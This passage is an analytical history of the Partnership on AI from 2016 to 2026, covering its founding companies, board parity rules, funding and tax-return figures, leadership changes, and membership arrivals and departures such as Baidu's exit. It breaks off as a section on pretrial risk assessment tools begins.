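# The Partnership on AI: its founding, governance, funding and membership, 2016 to 2026

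## How five companies founded the Partnership on AI and designed its board

The Partnership on AI (PAI), formally the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, is a US nonprofit with its office in San Francisco. It brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, such as charities and human rights organisations, to work out good practice in building and using artificial intelligence. Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016, and Apple joined four months later. PAI holds meetings, does research and publishes recommendations, but it has no regulatory powers, so companies can adopt or ignore what it recommends. In 2024 it grew to 128 member organisations, which it calls Partners, in 16 countries, according to its *Annual Report 24* (2025). Large AI developers started PAI and still help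 to fund it, so an obvious worry is that they also decide what it says or avoids saying. The founders addressed this when they announced PAI by saying that outsiders would get half the seats on the board.

### Why rivals wanted a joint body

Six people from the technical side of their companies represented the new organisation. Conn (2016), in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, names Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind as co-chairs, alongside Yann LeCun of Facebook, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Ralf Herbrich of Amazon and Greg Corrado of Google. LeCun directed Facebook's AI research, Herbrich ran machine learning at Amazon, and Rossi studied AI ethics at IBM Research.

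Their employers were competing hard. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks to recognise patterns in data, had greatly improved speech recognition, translation and image recognition within about five years, and in March 2016 a DeepMind program had beaten the world champion at the board game Go. Public unease was also growing. Horvitz and Ethan Fast, a doctoral student at Stanford, studied thirty years of *New York Times* articles on AI and found that coverage had risen sharply since 2009 and stayed more hopeful than fearful, but that worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs had increased. Research on the social effects of AI had not kept pace with the technology or the business. In Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, Horvitz gave this as part of the reason for the new body. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership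 on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote of breaking down barriers between the companies' AI teams and building new models of accountability.

Reporters saw self-interest in the partnership. Parloff (2016) judged in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that it aimed at least partly to defuse public concern. Kaufman (2016) wrote in *Tech Behemoths Establish Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* that the companies were also worried about possible government regulation. When Apple joined, Vanian (2017) observed in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group* that these competitors all stood to gain from countering negative attitudes to AI.

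Both accounts can be true at once. A scandal at one AI company can lower trust in the others, which gives rivals a reason to cooperate on standards while they fight over customers. Herbrich was open about this, and said the partnership would help "improve customer trust". But an interest in AI being trusted does not stretch very far when the way to earn that trust is for a member to withdraw a profitable product.

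### What the companies promised

The companies announced the partnership on 28 September 2016 at the New York headquarters of IBM's Watson division. TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016) reproduces the press release, in which the members commit to conduct research, recommend best practices and publish their research under an open licence. The subjects include fairness, privacy, transparency, the reliability of AI systems and how people work with them. Each founding company would contribute money and research resources and share leadership with academics, user advocates and other outsiders. Horvitz told Xconomy that the partnership was designed to be a "fiercely independent" nonprofit, though the companies did not disclose how much they had pledged.

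The founders also published eight tenets of responsible development. McGill University lists several, including protecting people's privacy and security and working on AI that people can understand. In later notices, PAI says that members "endeavor to uphold" the tenets, which is a much weaker commitment than an enforceable rule.

According to the release, PAI "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies", although US tax law lets a charity of its type lobby within spending limits. This was a statement of intent that applied only to PAI, and the companies kept their own lobbyists. An older version of Partnership on AI's *About Us* repeats that PAI "is not a lobbying organization" and adds that PAI means to be a resource to policymakers, for instance through research on policies for the development and use of AI. Such advice can closely resemble lobbying once a particular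 bill is under discussion.

### From ten seats to twelve

In September 2016, the five companies planned a board of ten. Parloff reported that each company would have one representative and that people from universities and nonprofits would take the other seats. In the release, the companies promised equal representation of corporate and non-corporate members.

Apple became the sixth founding company on 27 January 2017, when PAI confirmed it as a founding member, although it had not been part of the launch. According to the statement, reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), Apple had worked with the group since before the first announcement and was now formalising its membership. Apple had a reputation for secrecy among AI researchers, as IBTimes UK noted, and had published its first AI paper only the month before.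 PAI's *About Us* page now omits the delay, listing Apple among the six companies whose researchers set up the organisation in late 2016.

Founding companies each got a seat on the board. Intel, which joined as an ordinary Partner in May 2017 with 21 other organisations, had no seat until October 2023, when its research director Lama Nachman joined the board.

With six companies on one side, an equal board needed six people on the other, and PAI named them in the same January statement:

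- Dario Amodei, a research scientist at OpenAI
- Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society
- Deirdre Mulligan, of the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley
- Carol Rose, executive director of the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
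- Eric Sears, a senior program officer at the MacArthur Foundation
- Jason Furman, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, formerly President Obama's top economic adviser

The companies' directors were Horvitz, LeCun, Rossi, Herbrich, Corrado and Apple's Tom Gruber, who led development of the voice assistant Siri. Suleyman was no longer listed because Google and DeepMind shared one seat, which Corrado had taken.

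All twelve board members had equal voting rights. The board would set PAI's objectives and scope, and an executive steering committee would commission and evaluate activities within them. An executive director appointed by the board would run the organisation day to day. The board planned its first meeting for 3 February 2017 in San Francisco.

PAI says the six nonprofit directors, by joining the board, turned it from a group of companies into a "multistakeholder" organisation, in which companies, civil society and academics set norms together. The term doesn't specify how much weight each participant carries. The companies had invited the six directors, at least one of whom already supported PAI publicly. Kambhampati had welcomed its formation in a statement on behalf of the scientific society.

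### Who may contribute and who decides

Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes the rules that grew out of this arrangement. The first is board parity: the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and from not-for-profit organisations. Google and DeepMind share one seat, which rotates from year to year, so that Alphabet, the parent of both, does not get two votes. (Google merged its main AI research group into DeepMind in 2023, which leaves less to rotate.)

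Company directors represent their employers and serve limited terms, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (2018). That year, Jerremy Holland replaced Gruber as Apple's representative, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced LeCun as Facebook's.

Organisations can apply to become Partners at any time of year, and the board must approve every application. Companies that join make an annual charitable contribution, which goes to PAI's general running costs and cannot be tied to a project. Partners take part in PAI's discussions and working groups but do not control the outcome. PAI says it makes "independent determinations" to which Partners "will collectively contribute, but never individually dictate".

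Under that formula, no single Partner has a veto, however large it is. It is less clear what happens when several of the largest Partners want the same thing.

Directors oversee PAI's finances and approve its overall research and strategic framework, but they do not determine the substance or outcome of individual projects. The rule's stated purpose is to stop directors from dictating results, even when those results are "not aligned with the profit interests of founding companies". PAI evidently foresaw this conflict of interest, and on paper the rule addresses it directly.

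The board still has strong indirect ways to influence the organization's work. It chooses the chief executive and approves their salary, admits or refuses Partners, and approves the framework staff use to choose projects. Directors may not change the conclusions of a report on facial recognition, for example, but they can vote on a strategy that leaves the topic out. Outsiders would find this kind of influence hard to see, because no report would have been altered.

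### What equal numbers secure

If a motion needs a simple majority of all directors, it takes seven votes to pass on the board of twelve. With six company directors and six nonprofit directors, either group can block a motion by voting together. This protects PAI from an outright takeover by its corporate founders, but it helps less when a nonprofit director wants PAI to do something that every company dislikes, because a tied motion fails.

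It is harder to establish whether the board votes this way. According to Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, the organization makes its governing documents available to the public on reasonable request. The bylaw summaries on PAI's website don't specify a quorum, a required majority or a procedure for breaking a tie. The return reports nineteen voting board members but names only eighteen outside directors. The nineteenth is probably Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive, who was already a director when she began leading the staff. If so, the two sides are equal only without counting her, and she could decide a tied vote.

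Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), covering 2020, reports ten voting directors, all of them independent, at a time when Apple's Holland was on the board. The tax authority counts directors as independent if, roughly speaking, they take no pay from the charity and have no significant business dealings with it, so a technology company's employee can easily qualify.

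A larger weakness of parity is that it classifies directors by their employer's legal form. OpenAI's Amodei took one of the six non-corporate seats in 2017, and in May of that year Partnership on AI accurately listed OpenAI among its nonprofit Partners. But Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) noted that companies including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services supported OpenAI, and both Microsoft and Amazon already had directors in corporate seats. As an AI developer, OpenAI also had a stake in how the public and governments saw the technology. It added a for-profit arm in 2019. When Partnership on AI (2023) announced Brittany Smith, OpenAI's head of UK policy and partnerships, as a new director, it did not specify which half of the board she would join.

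By then PAI had changed the categories of board seats. Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*, a notice from about five years after the founding, set a target of eighteen directors within three years and opened the company seats to firms other than the founders. It also redefined the non-company half as "public benefit entities", which include public bodies and universities as well as nonprofits. The notice guarantees a "balance" between the halves, while the governance page specifies equal numbers. Rose, the ACLU director, chaired the committee that handled nominations, which is evidence that companies did not have sole control over who joined the board.

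Jatin Aythora, the BBC's research director, became chair of the board in early 2026. The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, is neither a charity nor an ordinary company, and Partnership on AI listed it separately from nonprofits when it announced new leadership from "BBC R&D, Capital One, and the Nonprofit Sector". Under the new definition, however, the BBC fits the wider category because it is a public organisation.

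Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists the eighteen directors on the board before August 2025. Eight came from Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta (formerly Facebook) and Microsoft. Another eight came from universities, foundations, think tanks and advocacy groups, and the last two came from the BBC and OpenAI. If the BBC is grouped with the public benefit directors and OpenAI with the companies, the board divides nine to nine. If OpenAI is counted as a nonprofit again, the companies are outnumbered ten to eight. If both are counted as companies, the companies have a ten to eight majority. PAI surely intended an even split, but that split depends on two classifications that PAI does not spell out.

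Parity on the board also does not determine which employees the companies send. The 2016 founders came from research and engineering. In August 2025, IBM's seat passed from Rossi to Roslyn Docktor, who, according to PAI, drives "the company's public policy agenda". Smith also held a policy post at OpenAI. PAI is not allowed to lobby, but some of the people overseeing it now handle their employers' dealings with governments. Two months after Docktor's appointment, PAI launched the SAIGE Council, an expert advisory body meant to support its "Excellence and Independence", according to PAI's *Workstream*. PAI's leaders apparently thought its independence needed more support than the division of board seats provided.

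## Who pays for the Partnership and who has led it

The six founding companies that took half the seats on PAI's first board also provided its first funding, through multi-year grants. Foundations and other corporate Partners have since contributed too. PAI reports that 53% of its 2025 revenue was corporate and 47% philanthropic. It does not specify how it classifies gifts from charities set up by companies, such as Google.org and the MetLife Foundation, which are both Partners.

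### The terms on which companies give

Each company Partner makes an annual contribution, which it can't tie to a project and for which it gets no goods or services in return. The Partnership on AI applies these rules to its "primary corporate funding" to prevent corporate funders from gaining undue influence over its agenda or particular programmes.

The rule prevents a company that dislikes a study of workplace surveillance, for example, from defunding it by paying only for other work. But the company can still stop paying altogether, and it can do so each year when its annual contribution comes up for renewal. The founders' multi-year grants were safer in this respect, because PAI's staff could annoy a donor without putting next year's budget at risk. A company doesn't have to threaten anything, because staff who depend on renewals can work out for themselves which topics might jeopardize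 them.

Some foundations tie their money to a purpose. Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Advancing Openness and Transparency in AI program* records $550,000 for a named PAI programme, $400,000 of it approved in August 2023 and the rest in July 2025. In principle, a foundation can therefore have more say than a founding company over which projects go ahead.

In May 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve the public. The grant is 5% to 6% of PAI's 2024 revenue. Four of the ten foundations (Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network) are also PAI Partners, and MacArthur's Eric Sears was vice-chair of PAI's board for years. So philanthropic money makes PAI less dependent on companies, but much of it comes from PAI's own Partners.

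### Revenue, spending and reserves

PAI's funding page links to its tax returns (Form 990). The news organisation ProPublica collects the main figures for each year in its nonprofit database, under the entry *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. The table gives them in millions of US dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
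| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | +6.63 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | +7.26 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | −1.10 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | −0.76 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | −2.46 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | −1.42 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | −1.55 | 6.59 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | +0.65 | 7.24 |

Revenue ranged from $6.0 million to $10.2 million a year. PAI ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, and over those five years its net assets fell by $7.3 million, or slightly more than half.

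The deficits were less serious than they look because PAI had savings to cover them. In its first two years it took in $17.7 million and spent only $3.8 million, because it had hardly any staff. It then hired people and spent part of those savings. At the 2023 rate, its reserves would have run out in about four years, but contributions rose from $5.9 million in 2023 to $8.4 million in 2024, which produced the first surplus since 2018.

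PAI also earned $523,230 in rent in 2024, apparently by subletting office space. It reported paying $637,513 that year for its own office rent, utilities and cleaning.

### How much depends on one company

PAI does not publish what each company gives. When the Chinese search company Baidu left, it cited the cost of membership, but PAI would not discuss Baidu's dues. Knight (2020) made a rough estimate in the Wired article *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*. Knight compared the $8.1 million of revenue projected in PAI's latest annual report at the time with its 23 for-profit members, and concluded that each gave a sum in the low to mid six figures.

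Dividing the one number by the other gives about $350,000, which is an upper bound on the average because foundations paid part of the $8.1 million and actual revenue fell short of the projection in 2019 and 2020. If companies supplied 53% of revenue then, as they did in 2025, the average was between about $140,000 and $190,000. The founders may well have supplied a larger share in those years, so this range is only a guide. Individual companies could have paid far more or far less.

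The 2024 tax return better shows how much PAI depends on its largest donors. To count as a public charity, PAI must show that at least a third of its support comes from a broad public. The calculation covers five years and excludes anything a donor gave above a cap of 2% of total support, though governments and publicly supported charities are exempt from the cap. For 2020 to 2024, PAI's cap was about $701,000 per donor. The amounts above it totaled $15.0 million, or 45% of the $33.3 million PAI received in contributions. The large donors' full share was higher, because each also gave the first $701,000.

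PAI passed the test easily, at 52%. The return does not identify the large donors, and some of them are probably foundations. But slightly more than $140,000 a year was enough to exceed the threshold, so it would be surprising if none of the founding companies had given that much.

PAI could absorb the loss of a company that gives $350,000, which is about 4% of its 2024 spending. Losing all the companies would be much harder. If they provide 53% of contributions and the total stays near its 2024 level, they give about $4.4 million a year, and PAI's net assets could replace that for roughly a year and a half. A typical company therefore has little leverage on its own, but several large ones that objected to the same piece of work would have a great deal, much as they would on the board.

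### Lyons, Finlay and the turn to policy

PAI had no executive director for its first year. In October 2017, it appointed Terah Lyons, who had been a technology policy fellow at the Mozilla Foundation. Before that, she had advised the US chief technology officer at the White House and co-directed its Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which drew up recommendations for a national AI policy. Her first tasks at PAI were to set up a steering committee of advisers from different sectors, choose priorities and start working groups.

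Lyons built most of the organisation. Its working groups began in 2018 and covered fairness and transparency, safety-critical AI, labour, and AI's wider effects on society. Annual spending rose tenfold between 2017 and 2020, when PAI reported 38 employees. In 2020, PAI also launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI system failures that now holds more than 1,000 reports.

Lyons left early in 2021. In a letter dated 12 February in the *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report*, Finlay (2021), then acting executive director, credited Lyons with guiding PAI "from its first steps to its greatest strides" but gave no reason for the departure. A few months earlier, Lyons had replied to the public resignation of Access Now, a digital rights group. Finlay did not link that resignation to Lyons's departure.

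The tax returns don't settle the matter either. ProPublica lists Lyons as serving through January 2021 and receiving $153,192 that year, compared with $240,516 for all of 2020. Samir Goswami, the chief operating officer, served through January 2022 and received $148,716 that year. PAI may have paid both for some months after they stepped down.

Rebecca Finlay, who joined the board in 2020, became chief executive in October 2021. PAI adopted a new five-year strategic plan that year after consulting dozens of Partners. The organisation stopped growing under Finlay, at least by the measures in its returns. Spending stayed between $8.0 million and $8.5 million a year, and the number of people employed during the year fell to 28 by 2024. The returns for 2022 to 2024 list Maria Manning as interim chief financial officer, and in 2024 PAI hired an outside firm to oversee its finances and operations.

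PAI's work moved closer to companies' products and to government. *Progress Through Partnership*, PAI's anniversary timeline, dates the organisation's entry into "the policy sphere" to 2023, when it held its first Policy Forum in New York and formed a policy steering committee. That year PAI also published guidance on releasing foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots) and a framework for labelling and handling AI-generated media. Ten organisations backed the media framework at the start. In 2024, sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, reported on how they had applied it.

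By 2025, PAI was contributing to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI under its AI Act. The EU had invited outside organisations to help draft the code, so this doesn't break the founders' promise that PAI would not lobby. But PAI now works on texts that directly affect what its funders have to do, which makes its independence from them matter more than when PAI mostly ran working groups.

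### Ten years of company chairs

Horvitz of Microsoft and Suleyman of DeepMind were the original co-chairs. By the 2017 tax return, Horvitz was the sole chair and Suleyman was an ordinary director. Horvitz was still chair in the return for 2023, and Sears was vice-chair throughout that period.

Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research, was the next chair. Holland had been on the board since PAI's early years and was chair in August 2025, when PAI announced three new directors. Jatin Aythora of the BBC took over in early 2026, after Holland's term ended.

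An employee of a founding company chaired the board for nearly ten years. It is hard to judge how much this mattered, because PAI does not say what extra powers the chair has and board parity applied throughout. But a chair usually has some control over what a board discusses, and an outsider in that position could at least put an unwelcome subject on the agenda. PAI also named two vice-chairs in 2026, Premkumar Natarajan of the bank Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab. Neither the chair nor either vice-chair now works for a founding company.

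### Microsoft's gift and the SAIGE Council

On 29 October 2025, PAI launched the SAIGE Council, a standing group of expert advisers. In the launch announcement, Finlay called the council "fundamental" to a commitment that PAI's guidance be of the highest quality and independence. Seven of the thirteen initial members worked at universities, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford. Three worked at AI companies: Joaquin Quiñonero Candela at OpenAI, Sasha Luccioni at Hugging Face and Abigail Sellen at Microsoft. Candela had earlier held Facebook's seat on PAI's board and has since left OpenAI.

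Microsoft money helped create the council. In December 2024, Partnership on AI (2024) announced a SAIGE Fund, "established with a gift from Microsoft" in honour of Horvitz, to support the formation of an international advisory body of experts. The council shares the fund's name and fits that description. It is less clear whether the fund also pays the council's running costs.

Microsoft's gift is awkward for PAI because it is corporate money for a specific purpose, which is consistent with PAI's policy on earmarking only because that policy is limited to "primary" corporate funding. It also means that one of the largest founding companies helped to pay for a body intended to strengthen PAI's independence. Microsoft may have had good motives, and there is no sign that it chose the body's members, but a foundation grant would have raised fewer doubts.

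The council could still make it easier to notice when the board approves a strategy that leaves a subject out, because outsiders could compare the strategy with the questions the council identifies as neglected. Before the launch, PAI brought 22 experts together in Chicago to identify neglected questions, and they raised subjects such as AI's effects on children's and adults' thinking, on jobs and on the distribution of power between societies.

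According to Partnership on AI's *SAIGE Council*, the members advise on PAI's new strategic plan and are meant to help develop a "Public Roadmap". Publication matters because Finlay chairs the council and its role is only advisory, so the board could ignore its recommendations without consequence if they stayed internal.

### Europe and the plan to 2031

In December 2025, PAI announced the eighteen members of a European Steering Committee, its first regional body. The committee advises on strategy, programmes and partnerships in the European Union and the UK, where 25 of PAI's 140 Partners were then headquartered. PAI lists the EU code of practice, the auditing of AI systems and the risks of AI companions among its subjects.

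Amazon, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a member, as do Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, IKEA's largest retailer and the law firm A&O Shearman. Other members come from research or advocacy organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Chatham House. Peter Van Dyck of A&O Shearman said the firm gets "a seat at the table where global AI norms are shaped", which helps it advise its clients. Under PAI's rules, a corporate contribution buys no services. That may be legally accurate, but companies clearly expect to benefit from membership.

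In 2026, PAI adopted a strategic plan for 2027 to 2031 and promised to publish the full text in August. The plan has five priorities and centres on trust in the "AI value chain", the organisations that build, supply and use AI systems. It emphasises human connection, well-being and shared prosperity.

Two projects accompany it. The Global AI Progress Hub will be a public website where organisations describe what they are doing to make AI responsible and what the results have been. PAI's Partners will use it first. An annual *Measures of Progress* report will then assess whether those actions produce results outside the organisations' own accounts of them. A working group of PAI community members and independent experts will guide the methods and editorial direction. The report will presumably assess PAI's corporate funders, and some of their employees could help decide how it does so.

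## Who joined and who left, including Baidu

Before May 2017, PAI had only its founding companies and three nonprofit Partners: OpenAI, the ACLU and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. PAI's *Our Partners* now lists 142. Most of the newcomers were nonprofits and universities, so companies are heavily outnumbered, but they still provide most of the revenue. PAI's *2024 Annual Report* puts the corporate share at 80% for that year. It fell to 53% in 2025.

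### From a handful of Partners to 142

The first large group joined in May 2017, when the Partnership on AI announced 22 new Partners. The eight companies were eBay, Intel, McKinsey, Salesforce, SAP, Sony, the online fashion retailer Zalando and a start-up called Cogitai. The fourteen nonprofits included UNICEF, Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival.

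Another 21 organisations joined that October, bringing the total to 53. Seventeen were nonprofits or university groups, including Amnesty International and the Oxford Internet Institute. The other four were the chipmaker Nvidia, the consultancy Accenture and the AI start-ups Affectiva and Element AI.

A year later PAI had more than 70 members, as Dai reported in the *South China Morning Post*. It then turned to the media, and the BBC and *The New York Times* were among ten organisations that joined in November 2018. Partnership on AI (2018) explained that AI could help people fabricate news and images but also verify what they saw. Partnership on AI's *New Partners To Strengthen Global Community of Practice* announced nine more members, mostly think tanks and rights groups, including Access Now, which resigned in 2020.

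By September 2019, PAI had 100 Partners in 12 countries. PAI's *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible AI* lists the accounting firm EY and United for Respect, which campaigns for low-paid service workers, among the latest to join. In May 2020, the Japanese investor SoftBank joined along with three research institutes. PAI hoped to reach the many AI companies SoftBank had invested in, according to PAI's *Building Responsible AI with New International Partners* (2020). PAI reported on a membership page from around that time that more than half its Partners were nonprofits.

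Growth then almost stopped. PAI had 105 Partners in August 2023, according to an announcement carried by Library Technology Guides (2023), although twelve had joined in the previous year. The 100 Partners of 2019, the four from May 2020 and these twelve add up to 116. Even if the 105 excluded the four newest Partners, at least seven organisations must have left between 2019 and 2023, unless PAI changed how it counts. Baidu and Access Now were two of those that left.

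The membership reached 119 Partners by March 2024. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2023* (2024) divides them into 19 industry, 26 academic and 74 civil society Partners. Knight had counted 23 for-profit members in 2020, so the number of companies seems to have fallen while the total membership grew. PAI put OpenAI in the civil society group, although OpenAI had a for-profit arm.

Many companies that have joined since then use AI but are not known for developing it. Ingka Group, IKEA's largest retailer, joined in September 2024 with the think tank Demos and two other organisations, according to Omidyar Network's *Partnership on AI welcomes Demos, Ingka Group* (2024). Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase have also joined recently. These companies have to decide which AI systems to buy and how to use them, and PAI set up an Enterprise AI Steering Committee in 2025 to work on such questions.

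Ten organisations with headquarters in seven countries joined the Partnership on AI in October 2025, bringing the total to more than 140. Several test AI systems or study their safety, including South Korea's AI Safety Institute, the testing company Resaro and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The ten also included Mila, the Montreal research centre founded by Yoshua Bengio, and Thorn, which works to protect children from sexual abuse.

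In April 2026, Partnership on AI added five more members: the law firm DLA Piper, the Spanish research foundation ELLIS Alicante, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, the Open Library Foundation and Windfall Trust, which wants the economic gains from advanced AI to be widely shared. That should have brought membership to at least 145, but the current count is 142, so a few other members appear to have left.

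### Why Baidu joined and left

Baidu runs China's largest search engine and develops self-driving cars and voice assistants. When Baidu joined in October 2018, the Partnership on AI called it the first member from China and promised to add others. Lyons said that any discussion of AI's future that left out China was "an incomplete conversation". Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said that AI's effects crossed borders and that the company wanted to learn from its international peers.

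CNN's *Silicon Valley is working with China to ease fears about AI* (2018) more accurately called Baidu the first Chinese company to join. WARC, a marketing information service, noted that the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology was already a member and that Baidu was joining during a US–China trade dispute.

Baidu had left by June 2020, when Knight reported its exit in Wired. In the part of its statement quoted by IndiaAI, an Indian government website, Baidu said that it shared PAI's vision and was discussing renewing its membership, but didn't mention money. Lyons said that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to rejoin in 2021.

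Baidu's accounts do show a weaker business. Baidu (2020) reported that total revenue in the first quarter of 2020 was down 7% from a year earlier, and that revenue from its core business, which excludes the video service iQIYI, was down 13%. It said it was closely watching the return on its spending. For the next quarter, it forecast between a 5% fall and a 4% rise in total revenue, and warned that the pandemic made the outlook uncertain.

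But Baidu could easily afford to stay. It held about $20.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March 2020. A contribution of $1 million a year, far more than the average company Partner probably paid, would have been about 0.005% of that. Companies do cut small expenses they can afford in a bad year, so the financial explanation is plausible if it means that Baidu no longer thought membership was worth the price.

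The political explanation relies mostly on timing. IndiaAI cites unnamed experts who connected Baidu's exit with worsening relations between the US and China. In October 2019, the US government had put several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which restricts American companies from doing business with them. In 2020, it tightened restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei and joined the Global Partnership on AI, a separate intergovernmental group, partly to counter China. Baidu was not among the AI companies listed in 2019, but it had reason to wonder how useful its membership of an American-led body would be.

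This explanation is questionable because relations were already bad when Baidu joined, and neither Baidu nor PAI gave politics as the reason for the exit. A company trying to distance itself from an American group would also have had little reason to talk about returning, although Baidu may have done so only out of politeness.

The exit is well established, as is the reason Lyons said Baidu gave, but the role of politics is not. My best guess is that the stated reason and politics both mattered, since a small expense is easier to cut when the membership it pays for has become less useful, but there is no direct evidence for this.

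Baidu does not appear to have returned. It is missing from the Partner lists in PAI's annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025. A lasting judgement that membership wasn't worth paying for, whether or not it was politically motivated, would explain such a long absence better than a temporary shortage of money.

*Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, overstated the effect of the withdrawal by saying it left PAI without a Chinese presence. The Hong Kong university's AI research centre and the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, a joint project with Tsinghua University in Beijing, were both on PAI's membership page from around that time. Both are also listed in PAI's *Annual Report 2025*, along with Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore that advises AI companies and policymakers on safety.

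When Baidu left, PAI lost its only large Chinese AI company, and it has not found another. TikTok, then owned by China's ByteDance, reported on how it applied PAI's framework for AI-generated media, but it isn't on the list of Partners. PAI can hear from Chinese researchers and safety specialists, but none of its members is a Chinese developer that could adopt its recommendations.

### Which Partners stayed

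News outlets reported Baidu's exit, but identifying most departures requires comparing PAI's Partner lists. The table shows how many early Partners were still on the 2025 list.

| Group | Number that joined | On the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Founding companies | 6 | 6 |
| Other companies that joined in 2017 | 12 | 2 |
| Nonprofits and universities that joined in May or October 2017 | 31 | 26 |

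Of the twelve other companies, only Intel and Sony remain. The missing companies are eBay, McKinsey, Salesforce, SAP, Zalando and Cogitai from the May 2017 group, and all four from October. The missing nonprofits are EFF, Human Rights Watch, the Future of Humanity Institute, Amnesty International and Doteveryone, a British think tank on responsible technology. The 26 that remain include Omidyar Network, which joined in 2017 and again in 2024, so it had probably left in between. They also include the Hong Kong university, although PAI now lists a different part of it.

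Companies have a reason to leave more often, because their contributions come up for renewal every year. The founders got more for their money because they had board seats. Intel eventually got a seat too, but Sony has stayed for years without one. As a result, the founders have been involved in PAI for far longer than almost any other company, and newer corporate members have done little to reduce their influence.

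The lists also give rough dates for some of the exits. McKinsey and Samsung were on the list published in March 2024 but not on the one in the next annual report. EFF and the Future of Humanity Institute were on the membership page that dates from 2020 or later but were gone by March 2024. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty were already missing from that page.

However, PAI's lists contain mistakes or omissions. The same membership page leaves out Google and Facebook, which had not left. The 2024 report gives a total of 128 Partners but names only about 118, and it omits the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which all appear in the 2023 and 2025 reports. A single absence may therefore be an editing error, but an organization missing from several lists in a row has probably left.

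PAI announced EY as a new Partner in 2019 and again in Partnership on AI's *PAI Welcomes Four New Partners* (2024), but EY is missing from the membership page and all three annual reports. Salesforce is also missing from the 2025 list, yet the same report quotes its chief ethical and humane use officer, Paula Goldman, on the Enterprise AI Steering Committee's work. Either PAI left Salesforce off by mistake or companies can take part in some of its work without being Partners.

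Absence from a list also doesn't show why an organisation left. The Future of Humanity Institute was already missing from PAI's list in March 2024, a month before Oxford University closed it. It may have given up its membership while it was winding down.

The absence of EFF, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty is more relevant to the charge of industry dominance, because all three often criticise technology companies. If they left in protest, Access Now's resignation would look like part of a pattern. But they could also have left because they had too few staff to attend meetings or had other priorities. Several groups that work on similar issues have stayed, including the ACLU, Article 19, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Upturn, so rights organisations have not left as a group.

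### Which AI developers belong

All the founding companies are still Partners, with Google and DeepMind listed separately. OpenAI is also a Partner, so PAI's members include most of the large American AI developers. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which develops openly available models, has been a member since 2017.

Anthropic and xAI are not on the 2025 list, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was on PAI's first full board while working at OpenAI. The list doesn't show why a developer isn't a Partner. It may never have applied, the board may have turned it down, or it may have decided that other groups were a better use of its time. Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI developers use, was a Partner in 2017 but is no longer listed.

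Inflection AI joined at the start of 2024, when its chief executive was Mustafa Suleyman, one of PAI's first co-chairs. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff that March, and Inflection was missing from PAI's next two annual lists.

These gaps matter most for PAI's guidance on releasing foundation models. Anthropic and xAI can follow that guidance without joining, but they have not made even the loose commitment to PAI's tenets that comes with membership. PAI can influence them only if they find its advice useful or if governments write it into rules that apply to everyone.

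## Two tests of industry dominance: pretrial algorithms and facial recognition

PAI adopted board parity and its funding rules to stop companies from deciding what it publishes. Two disputes between 2018 and 2020 give a rough idea of how well this worked. The first was about algorithms that help courts decide who waits for trial in jail. PAI criticised them, but some of its academic members thought the criticism was far too weak. The second was about facial recognition. PAI published a paper explaining the technology without taking a position on its use, and Access Now resigned a few months later.

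### California's plan to score defendants

After an arrest, a court must decide whether to release the defendant until trial. Pretrial risk assessment tools are statistical models meant to help with that decision. Their developers use records of past defendants to measure how features such as criminal history relate to outcomes such as missing a court date. The tool combines a new defendant's features into a score, which often places the person in a low, medium or high risk group. The Partnership on AI counts these tools as a basic form of AI, although most are much simpler than deep neural networks.

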